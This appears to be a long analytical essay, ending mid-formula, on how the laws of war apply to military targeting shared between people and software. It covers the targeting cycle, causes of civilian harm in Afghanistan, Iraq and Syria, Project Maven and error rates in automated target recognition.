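# Precision, civilian harm and the laws of war when humans and computers share targeting decisions

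## The rules for attacks and the steps of a targeting decision

Targeting means choosing what to attack in a war and what to attack it with. Armed forces now share that work between people and computers. Software searches images and intercepted signals for possible targets and calculates what a bomb will do to a building. Some weapons pick out and strike targets themselves. People approve the software's results, or watch the weapon and stop it if something looks wrong. Supporters expect this arrangement to hit the right targets more often and spare civilians, while critics expect it to lead to more strikes and less thorough checks.

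International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, applies to targeting decisions. It governs how all parties fight, regardless of who started the war. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The basic duty is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, nobody may make civilians the object of attack, and a civilian loses that protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as those using a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective.

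Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for buildings and other objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". That last phrase matters a great deal for objects listed in a database, because their status can change after they are recorded. A school can become a military objective when enemy troops occupy it, and can stop being one when they leave. The test also leaves room for dispute. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, includes objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, but acknowledges that those words are not in the treaty definition.

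If an attacker is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, which is a problem when software attaches a percentage to each classification.

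An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, unforeseeable deaths do not by themselves put an attack in breach of the rule, and an attack may breach it even if nobody happens to die. The rule concerns incidental harm, meaning harm to civilians and civilian objects from an attack on a lawful target. Wrong-target harm is different because the attacker aims at a civilian or civilian object in the belief that it is military, so there is no real military advantage to weigh.

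Article 57 sets out the precautions required in an attack. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations, and the riskier an operation is for civilians, the more care they must take, according to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and must not launch the attack if they expect excessive harm. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances rule it out. If several objectives would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one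 that endangers civilians least.

### "Feasible", the reasonable commander, and who must obey

The duty to do "everything feasible" is not absolute. Many states read "feasible" as practicable or practically possible at the time, taking into account military as well as humanitarian considerations. According to the legal analysis in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), feasibility depends on the operational environment, the time available and the resources at hand. A headquarters that plans to hit a fixed building next week can check far more than a patrol under fire. If software cuts a check from two days to ten minutes, the headquarters staff will struggle to argue afterwards that the check was infeasible.

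By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, calls the ban on disproportionate attacks "absolute and not subject to feasibility" (ICRC, 2020). Lack of time may excuse a less thorough check, but not an attack that the commander expects to cause excessive harm.

Lawyers then judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, rather than by what emerged after the attack. Quéguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, explains that the precautions are worded flexibly because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable, but insists that the rules still set clear standards of conduct. The standard protects a commander who checked properly and was still wrong, but offers much less protection to one who never checked, because the duty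 to verify also determines what he ought to have known.

Whether a reasonable mistake breaks the law is less settled. According to Just Security, distinction is an objective obligation, so the target must actually be a military objective, but the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is one. The American reading is more lenient toward attackers who relied on a machine, provided that relying on it was reasonable. Under either reading, the argument soon turns to whether the attackers failed to check something they could easily have checked.

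As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it without ratifying, and Israel has never signed. The core rules still bind such states, and armed groups, as customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as binding. The ICRC lists proportionality as customary Rule 14 and precautions as Rule 15, and holds that both bind every party, state or non-state, in wars between states and within them. Just Security likewise treats the definition of a military objective and the Article 57 precautions as customary law that binds the United States.

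The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt has been more disputed. In 2015 the US Law of War Manual denied that customary international law contained such a presumption, according to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) series. The manual's writers also worried that a presumption would encourage fighters to hide among civilians, as quoted in another Lieber Institute commentary. Under the 2023 revision, as reproduced by the Lieber Institute, decision-makers must now presume protection unless the information available indicates a military objective. This is arguably easier to satisfy than the Protocol's version, since some information can point to a military objective and still leave doubt. The Department of Defense added at the time that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

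### Six phases and one suspected weapons store

US doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which can overlap and repeat. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) uses the same six phases. The ten-day course includes one hour on the law of war and one on estimating collateral damage, and no lesson title mentions artificial intelligence.

Suppose that an analyst suspects a low concrete building in a town of holding rockets. A block of flats stands twelve metres away.

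In phase one of the cycle, before anyone has heard of the building, the commander sets objectives (in this case, to cut the supply of rockets to the front), priorities, criteria for identifying targets and limits on what subordinates may do. Article 48 and the duty of constant care already apply, because loose criteria at this stage produce bad targets later. Computers have a modest role in this phase. Targeting specialists, known in the military as targeteers, use them to search databases for targets that fit the objective. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge that meaningful AI support for this phase is probably still more aspiration than fact.

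Phase two is target development. Analysts open an electronic folder on the building and fill it with satellite images, intercepted calls and a log of the trucks that arrive at night. If the commander sees a high risk of a mistake, intelligence agencies can vet the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep this step optional because the agencies could not vet every target. A validation board then checks the target against the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when forces may fire) and puts it on a target list, or on a restricted list if, for example, cluster munitions may not be used against it. Hospitals, schools and similar places go on a separate no-strike list. The legal duty in this phase is verification under Article 57(2)(a)(i), and if the building used to be a furniture warehouse, the presumption in Article 52(3) is also relevant. Software can detect the trucks, link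 phones to the address and rank the building against hundreds of others. It can also produce a false positive, a civilian object that a system or analyst marks as military. Once that mark is in the folder, it carries over into every later phase.

In phase three, capabilities analysis, staff look for a weapon. They pick an aimpoint, which for a guided bomb is a carefully measured three-dimensional coordinate. Weaponeering programs use the building's size, shape and hardness and the bomb's angle of fall to predict the damage. Trained staff also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm, for each weapon they might use. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires them to use those forecasts to spare people, perhaps by choosing a smaller warhead or striking at midday, when most of the residents are at work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that such estimates hold only for the situation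 they were based on, and that minor changes can make them unreliable.

In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, and planners assign aircraft to it. The commander must judge proportionality at this point, under Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii). A computer can forecast deaths in the flats and damage to the rockets, but there is no agreed formula for weighing one against the other, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding by a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone. Strikes that raise graver concerns about civilian harm go up to the secretary of defense or the president. If attacking a bridge outside the town would stop the same rockets, Article 57(3) favors attacking the bridge. The residents remain protected even if the enemy has breached Article 58, which requires defenders to avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas so far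 as feasible.

Phase five covers mission planning and the strike. The crew or its controllers confirm the store's location and that it is still in use. They must warn the residents if circumstances permit, and Article 57(2)(b) requires them to call off the attack if, for example, a crowd gathers in the yard and the expected harm becomes excessive. Software can track movement around the site and report changes, and a weapon with enough autonomy may do more.

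In phase six, assessors work out whether the bomb hit, whether the rockets burned and what happened to the flats, often with software that compares images from before and after the strike. The Protocol has no article specifically on assessment. But a second strike is a new attack, so the attacker must repeat the checks, and customary law obliges states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, as Just Security points out.

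In a 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended automating the steps of the cycle where possible but warned of the temptation to rely on automation for expertise. They gave the example of weather data, which can pass from machine to machine until somebody bases a decision on outdated figures that no forecaster has reviewed.

### Planned and fast-moving targets

The weapons store is a planned target. Staff know it exists and either schedule a strike or keep one ready on call, which doctrine calls deliberate targeting. If a truck with a rocket launcher then leaves the building and drives off through the town, the staff switch to dynamic targeting, which usually deals with the current 24 hours and has six quicker steps. A drone notices the truck (find). Sensors establish where it is and confirm what it is (fix), then keep it in view (track). Staff check the restrictions, choose a weapon,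 estimate the harm and obtain approval (target). Someone then fires (engage), and someone checks the result (assess). If the sensors lose the truck, the staff probably have to fix its position again and may have to find it again. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can do nearly all of this alone, with a much shorter approval process.

The law is the same for the truck as for the store, but less checking is feasible for the truck. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to both kinds of target, but accept that staff may know a fast-moving one in less detail when they strike. Fast computers are most attractive in these cases, when people have the least time to question their output. The two kinds of target also overlap in practice, because crews normally strike on-call targets through the dynamic steps.

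### Two ways to share the decision

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or assesses targets, or plans strikes, for a human who decides. It may flag relevant information, predict where troops will move or recommend a target. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a human watches and can stop it. People decide beforehand on a type of target, such as a type of truck, an area and a length of time. The weapon, rather than its user, then selects the particular trucks that its sensors match to that type.

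A false positive from a decision-support system leads to an attack only if somebody believes it and acts on it, whereas a supervised autonomous weapon will attack on a false positive unless somebody intervenes in time. Blanchard and Bruun call these the indirect and direct routes to harm, and each needs different safeguards. Users of decision support need to be able to challenge or disregard the output, while users of an autonomous weapon depend on limits they set in advance and a working stop control. Decision support can also be used at any phase of the targeting cycle, but an autonomous weapon acts only during the execution of the mission.

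The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. How a system is used can also change over time. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) gives the example of the US military's Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video but which operators later used for targeting.

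Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude people's part in legally significant decisions, contrary to the common view that it merely assists. They have a point, because an analyst who sees only the twenty buildings that the software ranked highest has not chosen among all the buildings in the town. Decision support still leaves a point at which a person can catch an error, provided that the person has the time and information to do it. Article 57 puts its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it doesn't list which parts of the analysis they may give to a computer. Assaad and Dorsey hold that commanders stay responsible for verification and proportionality whatever technology they use.

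### What "precision" can mean

Much of the argument about precise warfare goes wrong because "precise" can refer to several kinds of accuracy. Weapon accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Identification accuracy is how often the person or object aimed at is what the attacker believes it to be. Predictive accuracy is how well the forecast of damage and casualties matches the actual results.

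If the folder on the weapons store is three years old, the rockets may have gone and the town may have opened a primary school in the building. A missile could then land within a metre of the coordinate in the folder, with near-perfect weapon accuracy, and hit a school. American missiles appear to have hit a school in much the same way at Minab in Iran in February 2026, after planners relied on an outdated classification, according to the preliminary findings that Just Security discusses.

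Better guidance cannot correct a mistaken identification, as some invented figures show. If attackers identify the target correctly in 90 strikes out of 100, and the weapon lands where they aimed it 95% of the time whatever the target, then on average 85.5 strikes hit a real military target and 9.5 hit something civilian that was mistaken for one. If weapon accuracy rises to 99%, the figures become 89.1 and 9.9. Greater accuracy does help people near a genuine target, who face fewer stray bombs and perhaps a smaller warhead, but only better identification reduces the number of civilian objects that attackers aim at.

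A prediction of civilian harm can be wrong even when a building is correctly identified as a weapons store and the bomb lands in the middle of it. The estimate may have assumed six people in the flats at midday when there were forty, or the rockets in the store may explode and bring down the nearest wall. Measuring the distance from the crater to the aimpoint would not reveal either error.

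## Where civilian harm comes from and what computers are expected to improve

Civilians die in attacks for several reasons, and a tool that addresses one may do nothing about the others. Whether computers can reduce civilian harm depends on which causes account for most of it and whether software can help with those.

### Five causes

Wrong-target harm happens in two ways, which Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) call misperception and misassociation in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. In a misperception, soldiers mistake civilians for fighters because of how the civilians look or behave. In a misassociation, the intelligence is correct but somebody attaches it to the wrong people. For example, a drone crew might follow a fighter's white van, lose it at a junction and then follow a different white van.

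Even when the target is lawful, a strike may kill civilians because nobody saw them. They may have been indoors all along or arrived after the last check. The weapon may also miss, or its effects may spread further than forecast, for instance when explosives stored in the target go off. One strike can combine several of these causes. In March 2017 the United States bombed a building in the al-Jadida district of Mosul to kill two Islamic State snipers on the roof. The attackers did not know that civilians were sheltering downstairs or that the building contained explosives. The building collapsed, killing 101 of the people sheltering there and four more next door, as Hathaway and Khan recount in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024).

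The last cause is deliberate or reckless attack. Some attackers mean to kill civilians, while others know they may well be hitting civilians and fire anyway. Recklessness is hard to distinguish from honest error. American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. The military disciplined sixteen service members but brought no criminal charges, because it judged the attack unintentional. Hathaway and Khan find substantial, though not universal, agreement among scholars that reckless attacks can be war crimes, but the treaty behind the International Criminal Court generally requires more than recklessness.

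### What studies of past attacks found

Larry Lewis of CNA has probably done more than anyone to count these causes. He and his colleagues first studied friendly fire, reconstructing incidents from investigation reports, combat system data and press coverage. They later applied the same method to civilian deaths. By 2022 they had analysed about 2,000 incidents, mostly from American and allied operations.

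Lewis and Ilachinski's best-known finding comes from Afghanistan, where commanders tried to reduce civilian harm between 2006 and 2008 but the number of incidents kept climbing. They attribute this to commanders' false assumption that civilians were dying because they were near genuine targets. In about half the incidents, forces had aimed at the civilians themselves, mistaking them for a military target. CNA (2018) gives the same proportion for casualties rather than incidents. The two measures can differ, since one strike may kill one person and another a hundred, so "about half" is best read as a rough figure.

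Two of CNA's cases show how such mistakes happen. In May 2011, soldiers at an outpost in Kunar province saw figures digging and moving rocks on a ridge. The outpost had been attacked every day for the previous week, and one of the figures seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The soldiers fired, killing a girl and wounding four others. The victims, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with sickles. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video told the crew that children were present, but the crew didn't tell the ground forces who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters attacked and caused 23 civilian casualties. More or sharper video would not have helped in Uruzgan, because the analysts had already seen the children.

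Once commanders understood the causes of civilian harm, the international force in Afghanistan changed its guidance and training. These changes began in 2009, and the civilian harm the force caused fell by 20% within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, reports that the changes did not appear to hinder the mission. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) puts international forces' share of civilian deaths at 39% in 2008 and 9% in 2012. A share can also fall because the other side kills more people, and Lewis considers the casualty figures reliable only from 2009. Still, the fall was large, and it came from changes in how people planned and fought.

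In Iraq, the main problem was at checkpoints and around convoys, where troops shot at drivers who seemed threatening. These shootings caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. In some cases, soldiers had warned drivers with green lasers, which the drivers took to mean "go". In Afghanistan, commanders banned warning shots after a few had hurt civilians, but total civilian harm rose because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

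Hathaway and Khan used a different set of records, more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Azmat Khan, a journalist, sued the Pentagon to obtain them. The *New York Times* compared the military's conclusions with reporting from the sites of nearly a hundred incidents and found that the two were very different.

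| Cause | Share of cases in the military's records | Share of casualties in those records | Share of cases at sites visited | Share of casualties at sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% | not given | 17% | nearly a third |
| Civilians present but undetected | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three-quarters |
| Secondary explosions | not given | nearly a third | not given | half |
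| Civilians entering after the weapon's release | more than half | 10% | not given | not given |

The shares overlap because a single strike can have several causes. The military probably recorded so many latecomers because they show up in the strike video, but video rarely shows that a dead man was not a fighter. A former senior official told Khan about misidentified targets, "Inside the military, you would almost never know." In all those records, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which officials visited the site and another in which they interviewed survivors or witnesses directly.

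So 4% is almost certainly too low for Iraq and Syria, but the right figure isn't necessarily half. The *Times* sample is small, and reporters could pinpoint the impact and find witnesses in only 35 cases. The wars also differed. The Afghan incidents included shootings by frightened soldiers on the ground, while the Iraq and Syria records cover only air strikes, many of them on buildings in crowded cities. The studies also don't cover every cause. Lewis and Ilachinski list weapon misses but give no share for them, and their framework covers only accidental harm.

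### The case for gain

The strongest case for computers starts from Lewis and Ilachinski's observation that, in most of the incidents they reviewed, the people who decided to attack did not expect to harm civilians. If so, better information could have prevented many of these deaths, even if commanders cared no more about civilians than they already did.

Using more kinds of data could help prevent strikes on the wrong target and harm to civilians whom nobody has seen. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for a suicide bomber, along with members of his family. He had stopped at his organisation's office that day. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the military counts visits to suspicious places as evidence of a threat, but has no matching process for visits that suggest someone is harmless. Software could keep a map of places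 that suggest a visitor is harmless. The technology company Palantir already sells a tool that searches a chosen radius around a target for entries on the no-strike list and in other data the user selects. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how those data could include phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers, which people struggle to search by hand quickly enough for a targeting cycle.

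Change detection addresses outdated information. In March 2017 the coalition bombed a supposed weapons factory in Tabqa, Syria, using intelligence packages that were ten and twenty-eight months old and described the building's earlier use as a bakery. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that compares the images behind a collateral damage estimate with the latest ones and flags changes such as extra cars beside a building. A similar program could warn a drone crew that the van on the screen is no longer the one they started following.

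Computers can also monitor the edge of the picture while people concentrate on the target. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes it easier to miss someone walking into the area. Crews in Afghanistan learned to widen the view before deciding. Object-recognition software could keep scanning for people and alert the crew. It could also look for a red cross or red crescent, which an operator might miss, perhaps because infrared cameras make colours hard to tell apart. Australian forces have tested this in field experiments.

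Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the argument from fear and fatigue, which he applies to robots that fire their own weapons. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier would shoot. It also doesn't get tired, or angry when a friend is killed. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and he thinks a machine could avoid this. Arkin is talking about future robots in narrow missions, and he asks only that they do better than human soldiers.

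The Kunar shooting fits his account of human weakness very well, but human mistakes don't show that a machine would make fewer. One of CNA's examples of flawed human judgment is a 2003 incident in which a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet over Iraq. The operator had failed to check the track, but the Patriot had already misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. People under fire also sometimes show more restraint than the rules require. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a convoy he was escorting in Afghanistan in 2010 came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because of the people nearby, and a gunship dealt with the attackers fifteen minutes later.

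The remaining claim is that software gives people more time to judge. In one of Lewis and Ilachinski's examples, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew had time to move for another view and saw that the two were children. If a computer does the searching and sorting, a crew may have more time for a second look like this. But commanders would have to set that time aside, since they could also use it to attack something else.

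People with quite different priorities support at least part of this case. David Deptula, a retired American general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, calls such tools "very, very useful". He is also unhappy about how long approvals took, including over 45 days for some targets in Syria, so speed is probably part of the attraction for him. He doubts that the tools would suit a war with China, in which he expects thousands of targets a day. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, thinks AI could help "militaries improve their track record", but worries that speed will leave too little time to check properly who is living near the target. In 2021 six states, including the United States, Britain and Australia, proposed that UN talks on autonomous weapons look for ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians.

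CNA also concludes that if autonomous weapons turned out to hit the wrong people less often than other weapons do, using them might become a "feasible precaution" under Article 57. A commander might then have to explain why he had left the decision to a person. The argument depends on autonomous weapons having the lower error rate, and the comparison would have to cover the same kinds of mission, since a low error rate against ships at sea is weak evidence of how a weapon would perform in a town.

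### The sceptics' reply

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) dismiss these gains as "imagined benefits for civilians in hypothetical scenarios". They argue that the pattern in practice so far has been more attacks with very little human evaluation. They write for Article 36, a campaign group, and want states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until there are international rules.

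They are largely right about the evidence for the gains. Lewis and Ilachinski matched types of software to causes of harm, then asked which types might have helped in Kabul. That is a reasonable way to find ideas worth testing, but it can't show how many lives those ideas would save. Lewis and Ilachinski don't see any military buying equipment for its value in protecting civilians, so they doubt that armed forces will even try. Armies bought guided bombs to hit targets more effectively, and any benefit to civilians was a by-product.

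Software may also add errors. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that a program trained on poor data might treat every civilian man as a fighter, or connect someone to an armed group because they went to the same school as a member. An operator short of time may then accept the result. Assaad and Dorsey consider the promised gains reasonable on the surface if developers build and test the systems as rigorously as other safety-critical equipment. They conclude from reports on Gaza that this has not happened.

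However, the two sides are partly arguing about different software. Lewis and Ilachinski mostly propose alarms that would alert people to a reason to stop, such as a person walking into view, a change to the building or a van that isn't the one they were tracking. Guyot and Moyes object to software that recommends strikes. A false alarm usually loses the crew some time or a target, but a wrong recommendation can get someone killed. The harm or success of one kind of software is therefore weak evidence about the other.

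The figures from Iraq and Syria are a more serious problem for the optimists. Latecomers, whom a camera can see, appeared in more than half of the military's cases but made up only 10% of its acknowledged casualties. Undetected civilians accounted for nearly three-quarters of the casualties at the sites reporters visited, and many of them were indoors. In one November 2016 strike, the coalition flattened a house to kill two fighters who had tried to enter the compound, and killed eight members of a family hiding inside, including a week-old baby. Iraqi and coalition forces had told residents to shelter at home, which made them harder to see from the air. Image software can't find people under a roof, so any improvement would have to come from other data, or from planners assuming that a house contains a family until they have good evidence that it doesn't.

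### A formula for expected deaths

A simple formula shows how these causes combine:

H = N × [m × a + (1 − m) × b]

*H* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *N* is the number of strikes, and *m* is the share of strikes aimed at a wrong target. The average number of civilian deaths per strike is *a* for strikes aimed at a wrong target and *b* for all others.

In an invented example, one strike in ten is aimed at a wrong target (m = 0.10), each of those kills four civilians on average (a = 4), and the others kill one civilian for every two strikes (b = 0.5). Out of 100 strikes, the ten mistaken ones kill 40 civilians and the other 90 kill 45, which makes 85 deaths, or 0.85 per strike. Misidentification therefore causes nearly half of the deaths, even though the force identifies its targets correctly nine times out of ten.

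Now suppose that new software halves the mistakes (m = 0.05) and reduces deaths around genuine targets by a fifth (b = 0.4), with a unchanged. In 100 strikes, the five mistaken ones kill 20 civilians and the other 95 kill 38. That is 58 deaths, or 0.58 per strike, about a third fewer than before. Halving the mistakes alone would have reduced deaths per strike to 0.675, and reducing b alone would have reduced them to 0.76.

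Misperception and misassociation count towards m, so wider data and warnings about swapped vehicles should lower it. The value of a depends on how many people are near the mistaken target and how quickly the attackers notice the mistake. In Uruzgan the pilots stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that some of the people running away were women. Unseen civilians, latecomers, stray weapons and secondary explosions all contribute to b, as do any deaths the commander expected and accepted. More accurate weapons lower b but not m, and may raise a because they are more likely to hit civilians targeted by mistake. N multiplies the other terms, so a force that strikes more often can lose the whole gain.

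Nobody has good values for these terms, least of all for m, because armies rarely find out that they hit the wrong people. The terms also affect one another. If software catches easy mistakes, such as a lone farmer who looks like a sniper, but misses a mislabeled crowded house, m falls while a rises.

Reckless attacks can raise m or b, but better information may not lower either. In early 2017 American planners were about to strike a house in Iraq where they believed Islamic State fighters slept, when someone noticed three children on the roof. By the next day the staff had added the children to the casualty estimate. They had also reclassified the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that they could attack without higher approval despite the children. The strike went ahead. The *Times* later found that twelve civilians had died, and it saw no sign of an Islamic State target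 at the site.

When attackers target civilians deliberately, they have identified their victims correctly, so a computer has no mistake to correct. Better sensors and more accurate weapons would help them kill more people.

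## Recognising a target and the errors that follow

How often attackers aim at the wrong people depends first on how well they and their software recognise targets. Software usually marks a target in four steps. First, it takes in data from a sensor, such as a drone's camera, or from communications, such as phone records. Then it reduces the data to features, which are measurable properties that help distinguish one kind of thing from another, such as a vehicle's length or how often somebody changes phones. Next, it combines the features into a score, which is higher the more a new case resembles the examples in the software's training data. Finally, it marks everything that scores above a cut-off.

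Engineers once picked the features by hand. In most current systems the training process finds them, and the engineers may not know what they are. The score is easy to misread. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance that the target is real only if someone has checked earlier cases with that score and found that four in five were real.

### A vehicle, a type of vehicle, a lawful target

Detection means finding that something is there, and classification means working out what it is. In an example from *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar systems, the program first locates a possible target in a large radar image and then labels it as an oil tanker. Whether anyone may lawfully sink the tanker depends on who is using it and what for, which the image doesn't show.

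An object's class is a better guide to its legal status in some cases than in others. A battle tank is nearly always a military objective, but a pickup truck may be carrying rockets or food, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer. Some tests don't separate military from civilian objects at all. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single class, "vehicle", so that it could test programs trained on civilian pictures. That was sensible for the study's purpose, but a program with a perfect score would still give a bus and a tank the same label.

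On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. They had aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. Project Maven's image-analysis software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, as Shabibi reported in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The attack killed two men in a van and blew off the right hand of their friend, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), Maven's part in the raid first became public in a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

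The software appears to have been right that there was a vehicle, but people had to judge whether the men in it were fighters, and they had about a minute to do so. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) takes the timings from a Pentagon report that NPR sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres without anybody trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of it. NPR calculated that the driver, at 15 miles an hour on an unlit road, had two or three seconds to react. The military treated his failure to stop as a sign of hostility.

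The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians. NPR reported in *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) that the military had concluded the men were combatants, though it found no weapons. A pilot had seen what he took for weapons exploding in the van, but the Pentagon's reviewers could not establish what the explosion was. They apparently never contacted Barakat. The analyst who summarised the case recommended a secret annex on the evidence that the dead men were fighters, but Central Command later told NPR it had no record of one. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

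Nobody has proved who the men were, but the evidence favours Barakat. An advocacy group has receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike, and the military has published nothing comparable. Larry Lewis, who led the CNA studies of civilian harm, told NPR that he would call it misidentification. If he is right, people made the error after the software had correctly detected a vehicle. Maven gave a commander a decision that he would otherwise have faced later or not at all. If the van had been full of armed men, the same detection might have saved American lives.

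### Test scores and unfamiliar ground

Maven's early results were modest. A week after combat trials began, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. By 2024, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures that The Kyiv Independent repeated. These figures are now dated, and the 80% and 60% come from different tasks, so they don't show Maven getting worse. The drop in snow still matters because newer tests have found similar drops when the scenery changes in other ways.

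*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026) suggests one reason. The researchers trained a program to name the type of vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) pictures, which are made from radar echoes and so can be taken at night and through cloud. They then blanked out the vehicles. On MSTAR, a standard collection of SAR pictures, the program could still use a thin border of ground to name the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing. On a second collection, ATRNet-STAR, it was correct 63.3% of the time, or 25 times the rate of guessing. Presumably each type of vehicle had tended to stand on its own patch of ground, and the program had learned to recognise the ground.

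That shortcut fails when the ground changes. Accuracy was 96.8% on scenes from the training data and 22.8% on new ones. Blanking out the background in the new scenes raised accuracy to 30.8%, so the background was misleading the program. Given only the background, the program scored 75.6% on familiar scenes and 6.9% on new ones.

A laboratory result like this probably overstates the problem for a large army. Public collections of radar pictures are small, whereas Maven's developers trained their software on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia alone, and varied training data usually helps. The task also required fine distinctions, and confusing two models of truck is less serious than confusing a truck with a rocket launcher. But the result does make a supplier's figure of 97% less reassuring if the test used the same terrain as the training pictures. An army usually can't collect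 thousands of labelled pictures of the next battlefield before it gets there.

Testers can look for such weaknesses in advance, but at present they mostly go through a program's mistakes by hand. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried using models that link pictures to words to group the mistakes and describe what each group has in common. On ordinary pictures, the method found faults that the researchers had planted. On military ones, it grouped the pictures by their surroundings, which the radar experiments suggest are worth checking, but the descriptions of the groups overlapped. The method is a promising way to speed up inspection by hand, but it can't yet replace it.

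Besides weather and terrain, the survey of radar recognition lists jamming, adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to make a program misread an image), and ordinary difficulties such as a vehicle seen from a new angle or partly hidden. An enemy can create several of these on purpose. The resulting errors are not random, because fighters disguise their vehicles and farmers don't. A program may therefore miss a launcher under netting but still mark a tractor in the next field. The proportion of civilian objects among its marks then rises, even if it marks no more tractors than before.

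### Rare fighters and the choice of cut-off

A program can perform as well in the field as in its tests and still flag many civilians, because fighters are a small share of the population. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. A program that flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians produces 27,000 correct flags and 9,700 false ones, so about 26% of the people it flags are civilians.

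The general formula, in which *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the program finds and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, is:

Share of flags that are correct = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

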